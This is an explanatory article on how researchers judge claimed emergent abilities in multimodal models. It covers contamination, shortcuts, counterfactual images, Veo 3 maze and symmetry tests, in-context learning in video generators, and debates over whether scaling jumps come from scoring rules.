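# Emergent abilities in large multimodal models, and how researchers tell them from memorised or shallow behaviour

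## What emergence means, and the ways a model can reach a right answer

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images and video. These models answer questions about photographs, read charts and generate film clips. Some can also do things their developers never trained them to do, such as solving a maze by generating a video of the route. Researchers call such abilities emergent, though the word has several meanings. A correct answer is weak evidence of emergence in any of these senses, because a model can often reach it without the ability being tested.

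Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a dog and asks how many legs the dog has. If the model answers "four", it may have counted the legs, or it may have given the usual number for dogs without counting.

### How the models work

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Most have three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, describe compactly. An image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. A projector, which is a small network, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, which has learned from text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of an answer *a*, given an image *x* and a question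 *q*, is

p(a | x, q) = f([P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where E is the encoder, P the projector, emb(q) the question in numerical form and f the language model. The semicolon joins the two sequences. Training on images with questions and answers makes the right answer more probable. In the largest system that Lee and colleagues built, the encoder had about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. They trained only the projector, so nearly all of the system had learned from text alone.

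Most developers train more of the model than that. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first phase that trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of image-caption pairs and similar data. The team then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion tokens of text, illustrated documents, questions about pictures and a little video. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) calls joining separately trained parts late fusion, and reports a shift towards early fusion, where images are present from the start of training. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) gives recent examples, including Kimi K3, whose developers trained its image encoder from scratch.

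Either way, the model has already learned a lot about dogs before it processes the photograph. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vision Language Models are Biased* that text alone contains many visual facts, so a model can learn that chickens have two legs without processing a picture of one.

A video generator works differently. Its usual parts, according to Alibaba's Wan Team (2025) in *Wan*, are an autoencoder that compresses video into a smaller array of numbers, a text encoder, and a network that removes noise. *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) describes the standard procedure. In training, developers add random noise to compressed videos, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new video, the system starts from noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the text prompt, until it has a clean compressed video,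 which it then expands into frames.

This process does not return the word "four". In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's video generator Veo 3 by giving it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, then judging the frames it generated. For the dog, a tester could ask for a video in which each leg lights up in turn.

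### Three senses of "emergent"

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) identifies three kinds of claim about emergence in research on language models, and all three recur in work on multimodal models.

One is a jump in performance with scale. In an influential 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, notes that they took the underlying idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More is Different". Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition as an example: a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. (Other researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, since a different scoring rule can smooth some of them out.)

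In another sense, an emergent ability is one that nobody trained for. Wiedemer and colleagues use the word this way when they report that Veo 3 can outline objects and solve mazes. Whether such a claim is true depends on what went into training, which is easy to get wrong. For example, the Qwen Team built a dataset specifically to teach counting, so a correct leg count from Qwen3-VL would not be emergent in this sense, even though counting looks like something a model might pick up by itself. Outsiders usually cannot check when a model's makers keep the training data secret.

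The remaining sense of emergence concerns an internal feature that formed during training. The standard example is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses to count. They made pairs of images that differed only in the number of black dots, copied the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the sequence) from one image's run into the other's, and measured how far the answer shifted. Of 784 heads, 43 had a marked effect, though nobody had designed them to count.

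A model can show emergence in one of the three senses without the others. OthelloGPT formed its internal board without any increase in scale. A model trained on counting can still develop counting heads, and an untrained ability can improve steadily with size and never jump. The senses can also coincide, as Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied text models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size that differed in their random starting values. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. Larger models acquired it earlier and more often. New attention patterns formed at the same time as the ability, and when the researchers pasted those patterns into a copy of the model saved just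 before the jump, most of the ability appeared. In this case, the jump and the formation of the internal feature were the same event, though the models had at most 410 million parameters and the tasks were very simple.

Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where successful performance comes with a compact internal representation that explains it. They doubt that even OthelloGPT meets this standard, because a later study described its internal board as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the model relied on the board was weak. Veo 3's maze solving would not meet it yet either, because all the evidence is in the output.

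### Five routes to "four"

Whichever sense of emergence is meant, the evidence usually begins with a right answer, so it matters how the model reached it. The tester hopes that the model counted the legs by locating each one and keeping a running total.

The model may instead have been trained on this very photograph and question and reproduced the answer, which is memorisation. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) describes how it happens. Developers collect a test's own files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that repeat its questions. They may also fine-tune a model on exercises that resemble the test, or deliberately add its items to raise a score. Contamination makes memorisation possible but does not prove it. Reddy and Karmakar note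 that a model may not have memorised a question even if it appears widely on the web.

A question's wording can also give the answer away. "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" contains the number, and vision-language models tend to answer "yes", so *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) leaves yes/no questions out of its counting test. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut, meaning that it lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure.

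A model can also answer from its prior, meaning what it expects to be true before it processes the input. Dogs have four legs, so "four" is a safe reply. The model may still use the picture when it answers this way. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, the answers hardly changed. The models had evidently recognised the subject from the image and then supplied its usual number. A model that does this with the dog uses the photograph only to identify the animal.

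A model can also guess, with a one-in-four chance of being right on a question with four options. The scoring software can add guesses too. The evaluator that Lee and colleagues used picks an option at random whenever it cannot find an answer in the model's output.

All five routes produce the answer "four". Testing a model on a thousand ordinary dog photographs would rule out luck but little else, because the usual number is also the right one in every photograph.

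A picture of a dog with five legs is more informative than one of an ordinary dog. Vo and colleagues used an image generator to add one leg to each of 68 mammals and 23 birds, then asked models the neutral question "How many legs does this animal have?" Researchers call a picture edited to contradict what is usually true a counterfactual image. Shown the five-legged dog, a model that counts correctly answers "five", while one that relies on the prior, or recalls the unedited photograph, answers "four". Alzahrani and colleagues sort replies into correct answers, biased answers (the usual number) and other errors. Models do far worse on counterfactual images than on ordinary ones.

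The answer "four" is still ambiguous, because a model that counts badly may also give it. On the black dots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the exact number 76% of the time and came within one of it 96% of the time, so most of its mistakes were near misses. Undercounting by one on a five-legged dog produces the same answer as relying on the prior. Images with two or more extra parts, some of which are in CounterCount, better distinguish miscounting from reliance on the prior. The answer "five" is ambiguous too, because every animal in Vo and colleagues' leg images has exactly one extra leg. A model that had trained on those images could score perfectly by adding one to the usual number.

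### Between recall and general ability

A model that adds one to the usual number of legs is neither recalling an answer nor counting, and much model behaviour may fall between the two. At one end of the range, the model reproduces a stored answer to this photograph. Further along, it combines fragments of several similar examples. Closer to general ability, it applies a narrow rule. It might count the paws along the bottom of the picture, for example, which fails when the dog is lying down. A model with general ability solves the task in a way that still works when the breed, the pose and even the kind of object change.

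Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured this range with three sets of 500 chess positions. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made the intermediate ones by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarding any result that was in the database. They expect models to handle these with a mixture of recall and known rules of thumb. They made the unfamiliar positions by placing pieces on the board at random, within the rules for a valid position.

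They define memorisation as accuracy on inputs like those in the training data, and generalisation as accuracy on inputs unlike them. The generalisation gap is the average loss on unfamiliar positions divided by the average loss on familiar ones, and a ratio near 1 means that skill carries over. These definitions sort answers by how familiar the input is, which is not quite the same as sorting them by how the model reached them. A model could calculate its way through a famous opening, so good play in familiar positions shows only that recall would have been enough.

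### Performance and competence

Researchers need to interpret wrong answers with the same care. Wiedemer and colleagues distinguish performance, which is what a test shows, from competence, which is what the system can do, and they treat their scores as a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. When they asked it to complete symmetrical patterns, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and by 64 on random patterns, so a tester who had tried only the worst prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

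A model's score also depends on how much it can reason before answering and whether the scoring software can read its answer. Alzahrani and colleagues normally switched reasoning off and capped replies at 128 tokens. When they let four models reason for up to 16,384 tokens, average accuracy on the edited images rose by about four points. Lee and colleagues tested questions that involve several images and found that 44.5% of one system's responses contained no answer the software could read, compared with 1.7% when the images were removed. A low score on these questions therefore partly reflects missing answers.

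Tests can also overestimate a model's ability, because treating its measured performance as a lower bound assumes that the successes came from the ability in question. Veo 3's interface uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that some solutions, such as those to Sudoku puzzles, probably came from that language model. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a separate language model, could not reliably solve the mazes and symmetry puzzles from the image alone, which makes that explanation much less likely for those tasks.

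They also treat even one success in twelve attempts as a sign that the model has the ability. That is reasonable for a maze, which a model can rarely solve by guessing. But on a four-option question about a dog's legs, a model that guessed every time would get at least one of twelve attempts right about 97% of the time.

Researchers therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each of which can remove a different rival explanation:

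| Kind of evidence | Applied to the dog | Rival explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The model marks each leg in a video, repeatedly | A lucky guess |
| Scaling curve | Small and large models answer the same questions | Smaller models could already do it |
| Training data | Researchers search for the photograph and question, or close copies | Recall of the test item |
| Withheld image | The model gets the question alone | The wording gives the answer away |
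| Altered image or question | The dog has five legs, or the question suggests a wrong number | The prior, recall of the original item, or a hint |
| New task | The model counts the limbs of a newly invented creature | Recall, and any prior about that creature |
| Stated rules and internal workings | Researchers change the activations that carry the count and check the answer | A right answer by some other method |

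## Demonstrations of abilities nobody trained for

The simplest way to argue that a model has an emergent ability is to show the model using it. Researchers who do this call an ability "emergent" if nobody trained the model for it. They pick a task they believe meets that condition, give it to the model, and publish the outputs.

In a well-known early case, described in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn. That version handled only text, so it had to write the picture in TikZ, a language for drawing lines and shapes with code. The result was crude but recognisable. The training data might have contained code for a unicorn, so the researchers deleted the commands for the horn and asked the model to restore it. The model put the horn on the head. Recall is less likely to explain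 this result than the first drawing, because the horn had to fit that drawing's coordinates. But the researchers published a few drawings rather than a success rate, and outsiders could not repeat the test exactly because OpenAI never released that version or its training data.

### Veo 3

In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues took the same approach much further with Veo 3. They tested it zero-shot, which means that the model received instructions but no worked examples and no further training. Their 62 informal tasks ranged from cleaning up noisy photographs to editing pictures, simulating simple physics and solving puzzles. For each task they generated twelve videos, watched them, and judged for themselves how many had succeeded. A selection shows how much the results varied:

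| Task | Successes in 12 videos |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Reduce a photograph to its outlines | 11 |
| Show a dropped rock sinking | 10 |
| Complete a 4×4 Sudoku | 8 |
| Drive a robot to a blue area | 7 |
| Cover each object in a different flat colour | 4 |
| Walk a mouse through a maze to the cheese | 2 |
| Colour a black-and-white photograph | 1 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |
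| Complete a grid by a rule shown in other grids | 1 |

These counts depend on how strict the judge is. When the prompt asked for a person to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium, 11 of the 12 videos showed the person doing it with a tool, but only one of those 11 did so without anything passing through the glass. The researchers also report that Veo 3 could not tie two ropes together, find a word in a grid of letters, or point out all five differences between two pictures.

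They then measured seven tasks more carefully, including maze solving. They generated 50 random mazes for each of three grid sizes and drew ten irregular ones by hand, which they flipped and rotated to make 40. The prompt told Veo 3 to slide a red circle along the path to a green one. A program traced the red circle frame by frame and rejected any video in which it crossed a wall or the goal moved. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5×5 mazes within ten attempts. Veo 2, which Google had announced five months before Veo 3, solved only 14%, mostly because it made illegal moves early in the video.

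A score over ten attempts looks better than a score for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and this reaches 78% when *p* is only about 14%. Mazes differ in difficulty, so Veo 3's average for a single attempt must have been at least that, but it could have been well below 78%. Lucky guesses count too. In another of the seven tasks, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, which contained between one and nine. It got the number right within ten attempts for up to 93% of the pictures. Random guessing would manage 69%, by the same formula with *p* = 1/9, and Veo 2 did about that well.

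Veo 3 is unlikely to have recalled the solutions because the mazes were new, but the test cannot rule out that it trained on videos of other mazes. The irregular mazes provide a little evidence on this point. Nano Banana, Google's image-editing model, matched or beat Veo 3 on the rectangular mazes but solved none of the irregular ones. When given the mazes as text, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, beat Veo 3 on small ones but fell behind on 9×9 grids. The format of a maze can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of model.

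The symmetry task gives better evidence against recall. Veo 3 saw a grid with a coloured pattern on the left half and had to mirror it on the right, with every cell correct. Half the patterns were familiar shapes such as hearts and letters, and the other half were random. A model that relied on remembered shapes should do worse on the random patterns. With the prompt used in the main test, Veo 3 completed 65% of the random patterns correctly on a single attempt, compared with 42% of the shapes. However, the result depended on the wording. Veo 3 did better on random patterns with five of the ten prompts tried, and better on shapes with the other five. Most prompts that told it to "reflect" the pattern produced better results on random patterns, while most that told it to fill in the empty cells produced better results on shapes. Veo 3 may mirror the pattern under one kind of instruction and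 complete a familiar picture under the other, though the study did not test this.

In visual analogy tests, Veo 3 was shown one object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. It could do this for changes of colour and size, but scored below the one-in-three chance level on reflections and rotations. Taking a majority vote over more attempts lowered the score further, so the errors were systematic. Veo 3 usually reflected or rotated the object, but along the wrong axis.

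The researchers argue that nobody trained Veo 3 for these abilities, based on how developers train video models in general. They say that removing noise is the only one of the perceptual tasks that is part of that training. Their argument concerns the training objective, and the training videos could still contain plenty of relevant material. There is a hint of this in their own results. Veo 3 separated objects from their background more accurately when the prompt asked for a green background instead of a white one (an overlap score of 0.74 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect), and the researchers suggest that the many green-screen videos in circulation may be the reason.

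### A less favourable test

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that video models were not yet ready. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 items in 12 categories: visual detail, tracing a path, real-world space, 3D geometry, 2D geometry, physics, rotation, tables and charts, counting, computer interfaces, robot manipulation and medical images. Experts took most items from existing tests of image reasoning and rewrote them as instructions for a video. Each of six models made six videos per item, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them from 0 to 4 on five criteria.

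| Model | Overall | Follows the instruction | Visual stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 2.43 |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 1.41 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Veo 3 Fast | 1.44 | 0.56 | 1.88 |
| Veo 3 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 1.89 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1.66 | 0.48 | 2.39 |
| Sora 2 | 1.72 | 0.59 | 2.32 |

The overall score overstates the models' ability, because it averages how well a video follows the instruction with how good it looks. Kling produced the steadiest videos but almost never did what the prompt asked. The best model scored only 0.59 out of 4 for following the instruction.

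Veo 3 did best on real-world space (2.10) and worst on medical images (0.30), where zooming in distorted the organs. In the researchers' own review of its videos, it could follow a short path with few branches and bounce an object off a surface plausibly, but it failed almost every time on longer, highly branched routes. Objects moved or changed while it was counting them, and when the task was to handle a particular cucumber, it generated a new one.

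The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, and they mostly used clean pictures they had designed. Guo and colleagues averaged over all attempts on questions that experts had picked from harder tests. A model that solves a task one time in seven looks capable by the first method and unreliable by the second, and both descriptions are accurate. MME-CoF has only about five items per category, which is too few to rank models or skills finely.

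Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour is "pattern-driven, not principle-driven". Their scores do not establish this, because a low score does not identify which step failed. A model could work out the right route and still fail because it cannot keep the maze's walls in place for eight seconds.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Some tasks are hard to describe in words, which puts zero-shot tests at a disadvantage. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether video generators do better when the prompt also contains solved examples. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model improves at a task because of examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The team used Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, neither of which had been modified for the purpose.

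They could not tell which tasks had been in the training data, so they invented some. The main one scrambles the colours of a picture. A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red (*r*), green (*g*) and blue (*b*). The new values are

r_new = 255 − b

g_new = g

b_new = (r + 128) mod 256

where "mod 256" means subtracting 256 if the total is 256 or more. Take a pixel of pale blue sky with the values (150, 200, 250). Its new red is 255 − 250 = 5, and its green stays at 200. For the new blue, 150 + 128 = 278, which wraps round to 22. The pixel becomes (5, 200, 22), a strong green.

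The researchers scored each output by averaging the squared differences between its colour values and the correct ones, then dividing by the same average for the original picture. Returning the picture unchanged therefore scores 100%, and a perfect answer scores 0%. On the sky pixel, a model that corrected the red but left the blue at 250 would score 71%.

Omni 1.1 received 50 nature photographs, each with zero to ten examples made from other photographs. Every prompt also described the rule in words, so any improvement had to come from the examples. With the description alone, the error was near 100%, no better than leaving the picture untouched. One example reduced it substantially. After that, each doubling of the number of examples cut the error by 5.9%. At this rate, going from one example to eight removes only about a sixth of the remaining error.

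As a check, the team ran the same test on conversion to greyscale, which almost certainly appeared in the model's training data, and found that examples did not help. Two other familiar effects, brightening and solarising (inverting the brighter values), also started with much lower errors than the invented scrambles. We would expect these results if the scrambles were new to the model.

The benefit held across most prompt formats. Examples can be supplied as separate files, as tiles in one picture or as successive parts of a video, and the model can edit an existing video or make a new one. The team tried 32 such formats on still pictures. A single example lowered the error in 31 of them, and four examples beat one in 28. On moving video, four beat one in only 20 of 32 formats. Where more examples did not help, the model had usually mixed elements from several examples.

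Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret these gains using a distinction from research on language models. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify which task the prompt is asking for, and the model can already do that task. In task learning, the model works out a rule from the examples that it could not apply before. A large gain from the first example with little further improvement suggests recognition, while a steady gain over many examples suggests learning. They accept that the pattern of gains alone cannot separate the two.

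One of their results weakens the case that the model learned a rule in the colour test. Showing it only a finished picture helped nearly as much as showing it a picture before and after the change. Without the original, the finished picture does not show which number went where. A model could still lower its error by imitating the finished picture's colours without applying the formula.

The recognition side of the distinction is clearest in surface normal estimation, where the model has to recolour a film so that each colour shows which way a surface is facing. Any code that matches colours to directions would do, but without examples the model has to guess which one the researchers use, and Omni 1.1 was wrong by 72.4 degrees on average. When the researchers rotated all its answers together to best fit the correct code, the error fell to 55.3 degrees, which means much of the original error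 came from using a different code. On this corrected measure, one example reduced the error to 47.0 degrees and five reduced it to 46.1. The first example evidently did more than reveal the code, and the other four added almost nothing. Seedance 2.5 kept improving, from 60.9 degrees to 49.3 with five examples. Specialised systems typically reach 13 to 25 degrees on standard tests of this skill.

For object segmentation, where the model colours each object throughout a video, the example was the correct colouring of the video's first frame. A model could lower its error by copying that colouring onto every later frame, so the researchers calculated the error from copying alone, which was 77.3%. With the example, Omni 1.1's error fell from 83.2% to 61.8%, and Seedance 2.5's fell from 83.5% to 50.8%. Both did better than copying, so they must have followed the objects to some extent as they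 moved.

Examples helped less consistently with reasoning. On VBVR-Pro, a set of 50 visual puzzles, five examples reduced Omni 1.1's error too little to make a clear difference. On 9×9 mazes, redrawn as realistic hedge mazes, its improvement became statistically significant only with five examples. It also got better at simulating grids in which cells switch on and off by simple invented rules, even though the prompt already stated the rule. Seedance 2.5 often got worse again on the mazes and grids when given more examples.

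A test with a falling ball shows how hard such scores can be to interpret. The model had to animate the ball as it rolled over obstacles into one of three containers. Its error was lowest with two or three examples and rose with more. Examples drawn as simple sketches improved Omni 1.1's answers on realistic scenes, so it was using something in them other than their visual style. Realistic examples, however, raised its error on sketches. The researchers suspect this happened because the model coloured the ball red, as in the realistic scenes, while the scoring program was set to detect a white one. In one published example counted as a success, the ball reached the right container but moved at quite the wrong speed.

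They think most of the remaining errors on smaller mazes were visual ones, in which the layout changed or a second runner appeared. If so, some of the failures that Guo and colleagues attributed to poor reasoning may also have been failures to keep the scene stable.

### Understanding images

One demonstration from vision-language models is working out where a photograph was taken. *Where on Earth?* (2025) describes this as combining clues such as signs, architecture and vegetation into a location. Its benchmark, EarthWhere, is difficult for current models even though it allows web searches. A model may also answer correctly because it trained on the same photograph or found it in a search. *Where or Who?* (2026) identifies a less obvious problem, leakage through the photographer, and reports that it changes which systems rank highest. For instance, if one person's pictures are in both the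 training data and the test, a model could recognise that person's style and guess the place from it.

Hochlehnert and colleagues provide a more controlled example, using the small open video model Wan 2.1. They gave it the end of one part of a clip and three possible continuations, which showed the same event at the same moment, filmed from the left, the centre and the right. They added noise to each continuation and measured how accurately the model could predict that noise given the earlier frames. The continuation with the most accurate prediction counted as the model's choice, so the model did not generate any video. It chose the correct camera in 197 of 198 cases, where chance would give 66.

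This shows that the model uses the earlier frames. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the scene in three dimensions, because the right continuation shares its background with those frames, and the model could identify it by matching backgrounds alone.

### From one success to a general claim

A demonstration can establish that a behaviour occurs, as when Veo 3 produced legal routes through newly made mazes. It doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see the same result, because researchers choose the conditions. Wiedemer and colleagues describe their figures as best-effort estimates with carefully chosen prompts. For VBVR-Pro, Hochlehnert and colleagues gave each model the prompt format that had worked best for it. These choices are reasonable when the aim is to find out whether an ability exists, and both teams publish their failure rates. A single impressive clip on a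 project page doesn't show how often the model failed.

The best prompt can also be hard to guess. Veo 3 tends to keep animating a scene after it has finished the task, which can spoil a correct answer. Wiedemer and colleagues found that asking for a spinning colour wheel in one corner helped, because it gave the model something to move while the rest of the picture stayed still.

It is also becoming harder to tell whether anyone trained a model for a skill. VBVR-Pro includes separate training examples for each of its 50 puzzles, so developers can now train video models on such tasks. They could routinely train Veo 3's successors on a skill that Veo 3 was plausibly never trained for, and a demonstration would look the same in either case. Some researchers avoid this problem by training their own video model on physics clips whose contents they know, and others by testing models on newly invented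 games.

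## How abilities change as models grow

A demonstration covers only one model, so to see how an ability develops, researchers test a family of models that differ mainly in size. They plot the results as a scaling curve, which shows the score on one task against the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training. Developers can use small, cheap models to forecast how a larger one will perform if the curve climbs steadily, but not if it stays flat and then rises sharply.

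*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. One example is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, with two solved examples in each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

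GPT-3 and LaMDA are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about how to interpret the curves. By 2022 it was clear that different models start to succeed at the same task at different scales. LaMDA needed about five times as much computation as GPT-3 to start getting arithmetic problems right. Google's later PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, beat chance on 14 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because of better training data. A flat curve also didn't reliably predict that larger models would keep failing. The largest GPT-3 model failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause. A 540-billion-parameter PaLM model of broadly the same design later beat chance on that test.

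### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve steadily and the scoring rule makes this improvement look like a jump.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

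| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column falls in proportion to the errors, while the middle one multiplies eightfold. Further down the scale the effect is stronger. A model that gets half its tokens right produces a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with 100 questions would give it a score of exactly zero nine times out of ten. On a graph it would look as if it had no ability at all. (Errors in real models are not independent, as the paper acknowledges, but the approximation gives curves much like the published ones.)

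Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required an exact match, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump as models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

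They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that includes the arithmetic problems above. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice, where a model gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Many tasks are scored under several rules, and the jumps rarely appeared under the others, though the 92% figure would mean less if most tasks used those two rules anyway. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, there are also many chances to find a jump by accident.

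The most direct test used vision models, for which the researchers knew of no reported jumps in ability. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff they had picked, an "ability to reconstruct images" appeared suddenly at a certain size. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving a point only when a model classified several in a row correctly.

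These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large models may still have emergent abilities.

The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since a phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of score depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. Veo 3's mazes are another example, because a single step through a wall spoils the video. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step route only 36% of the time, and a user who wants the route would notice a jump in that figure. For forecasting, though, the smoother score is more useful because it shows progress that the strict one misses.

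### A threshold in the training loss

Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother scores. Much of the evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which plots performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%.

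Researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight of these, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models with the same loss did about equally well whatever their size.

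Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This also accounts for the older curves. With a fixed amount of training data, loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. A threshold η in the loss then implies a threshold in size, at N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). It also explains how a smaller model can have an ability that a larger one lacks. LLaMA-13B, which Meta trained on more text than GPT-3, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

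To answer the objection about scoring rules, the team rescored the two exam sets using the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. Brier scores did improve before the threshold, but this need not mean that the models were getting better at identifying the correct answers. A model that is certain of an option picked at random scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives all four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, none of the models did better than 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappear, so some of the smooth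 improvement they found may also have come from lower confidence.

Du and colleagues found that scores climb gradually, rather than jump, once the loss falls below 2.2. They checked the smoother scores only on exam questions, where the climb might begin when models learn to answer in multiple-choice format. That explanation doesn't cover the word problems, which have no options to choose from, but the team scored those only by exact match. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, and they warn that larger models may not reveal any further thresholds.

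*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule would not give a shallower model that ability. This shows that a real threshold is possible, though the task is artificial. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also observed sharp changes in smooth scores and in models' internal representations.

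### What an average can hide

A model's average score can stay flat while its performance on easy and hard questions changes. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on hard questions fell before they rose. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the average barely moved. The average rose sharply when scores on easy questions started to improve again. Wu and Lo built a method to forecast this rise by tracking the two groups separately.

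Chance also affects whether a model of a given size gains an ability. Because training is expensive, most scaling curves use only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small text models 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between.

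Random variation between training runs can produce a jump even when nothing changes suddenly. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 0% or 90%, and will probably report a threshold at the first size that scores 90%. In a related counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one seed that gave a sudden jump and another that gave a nearly straight line.

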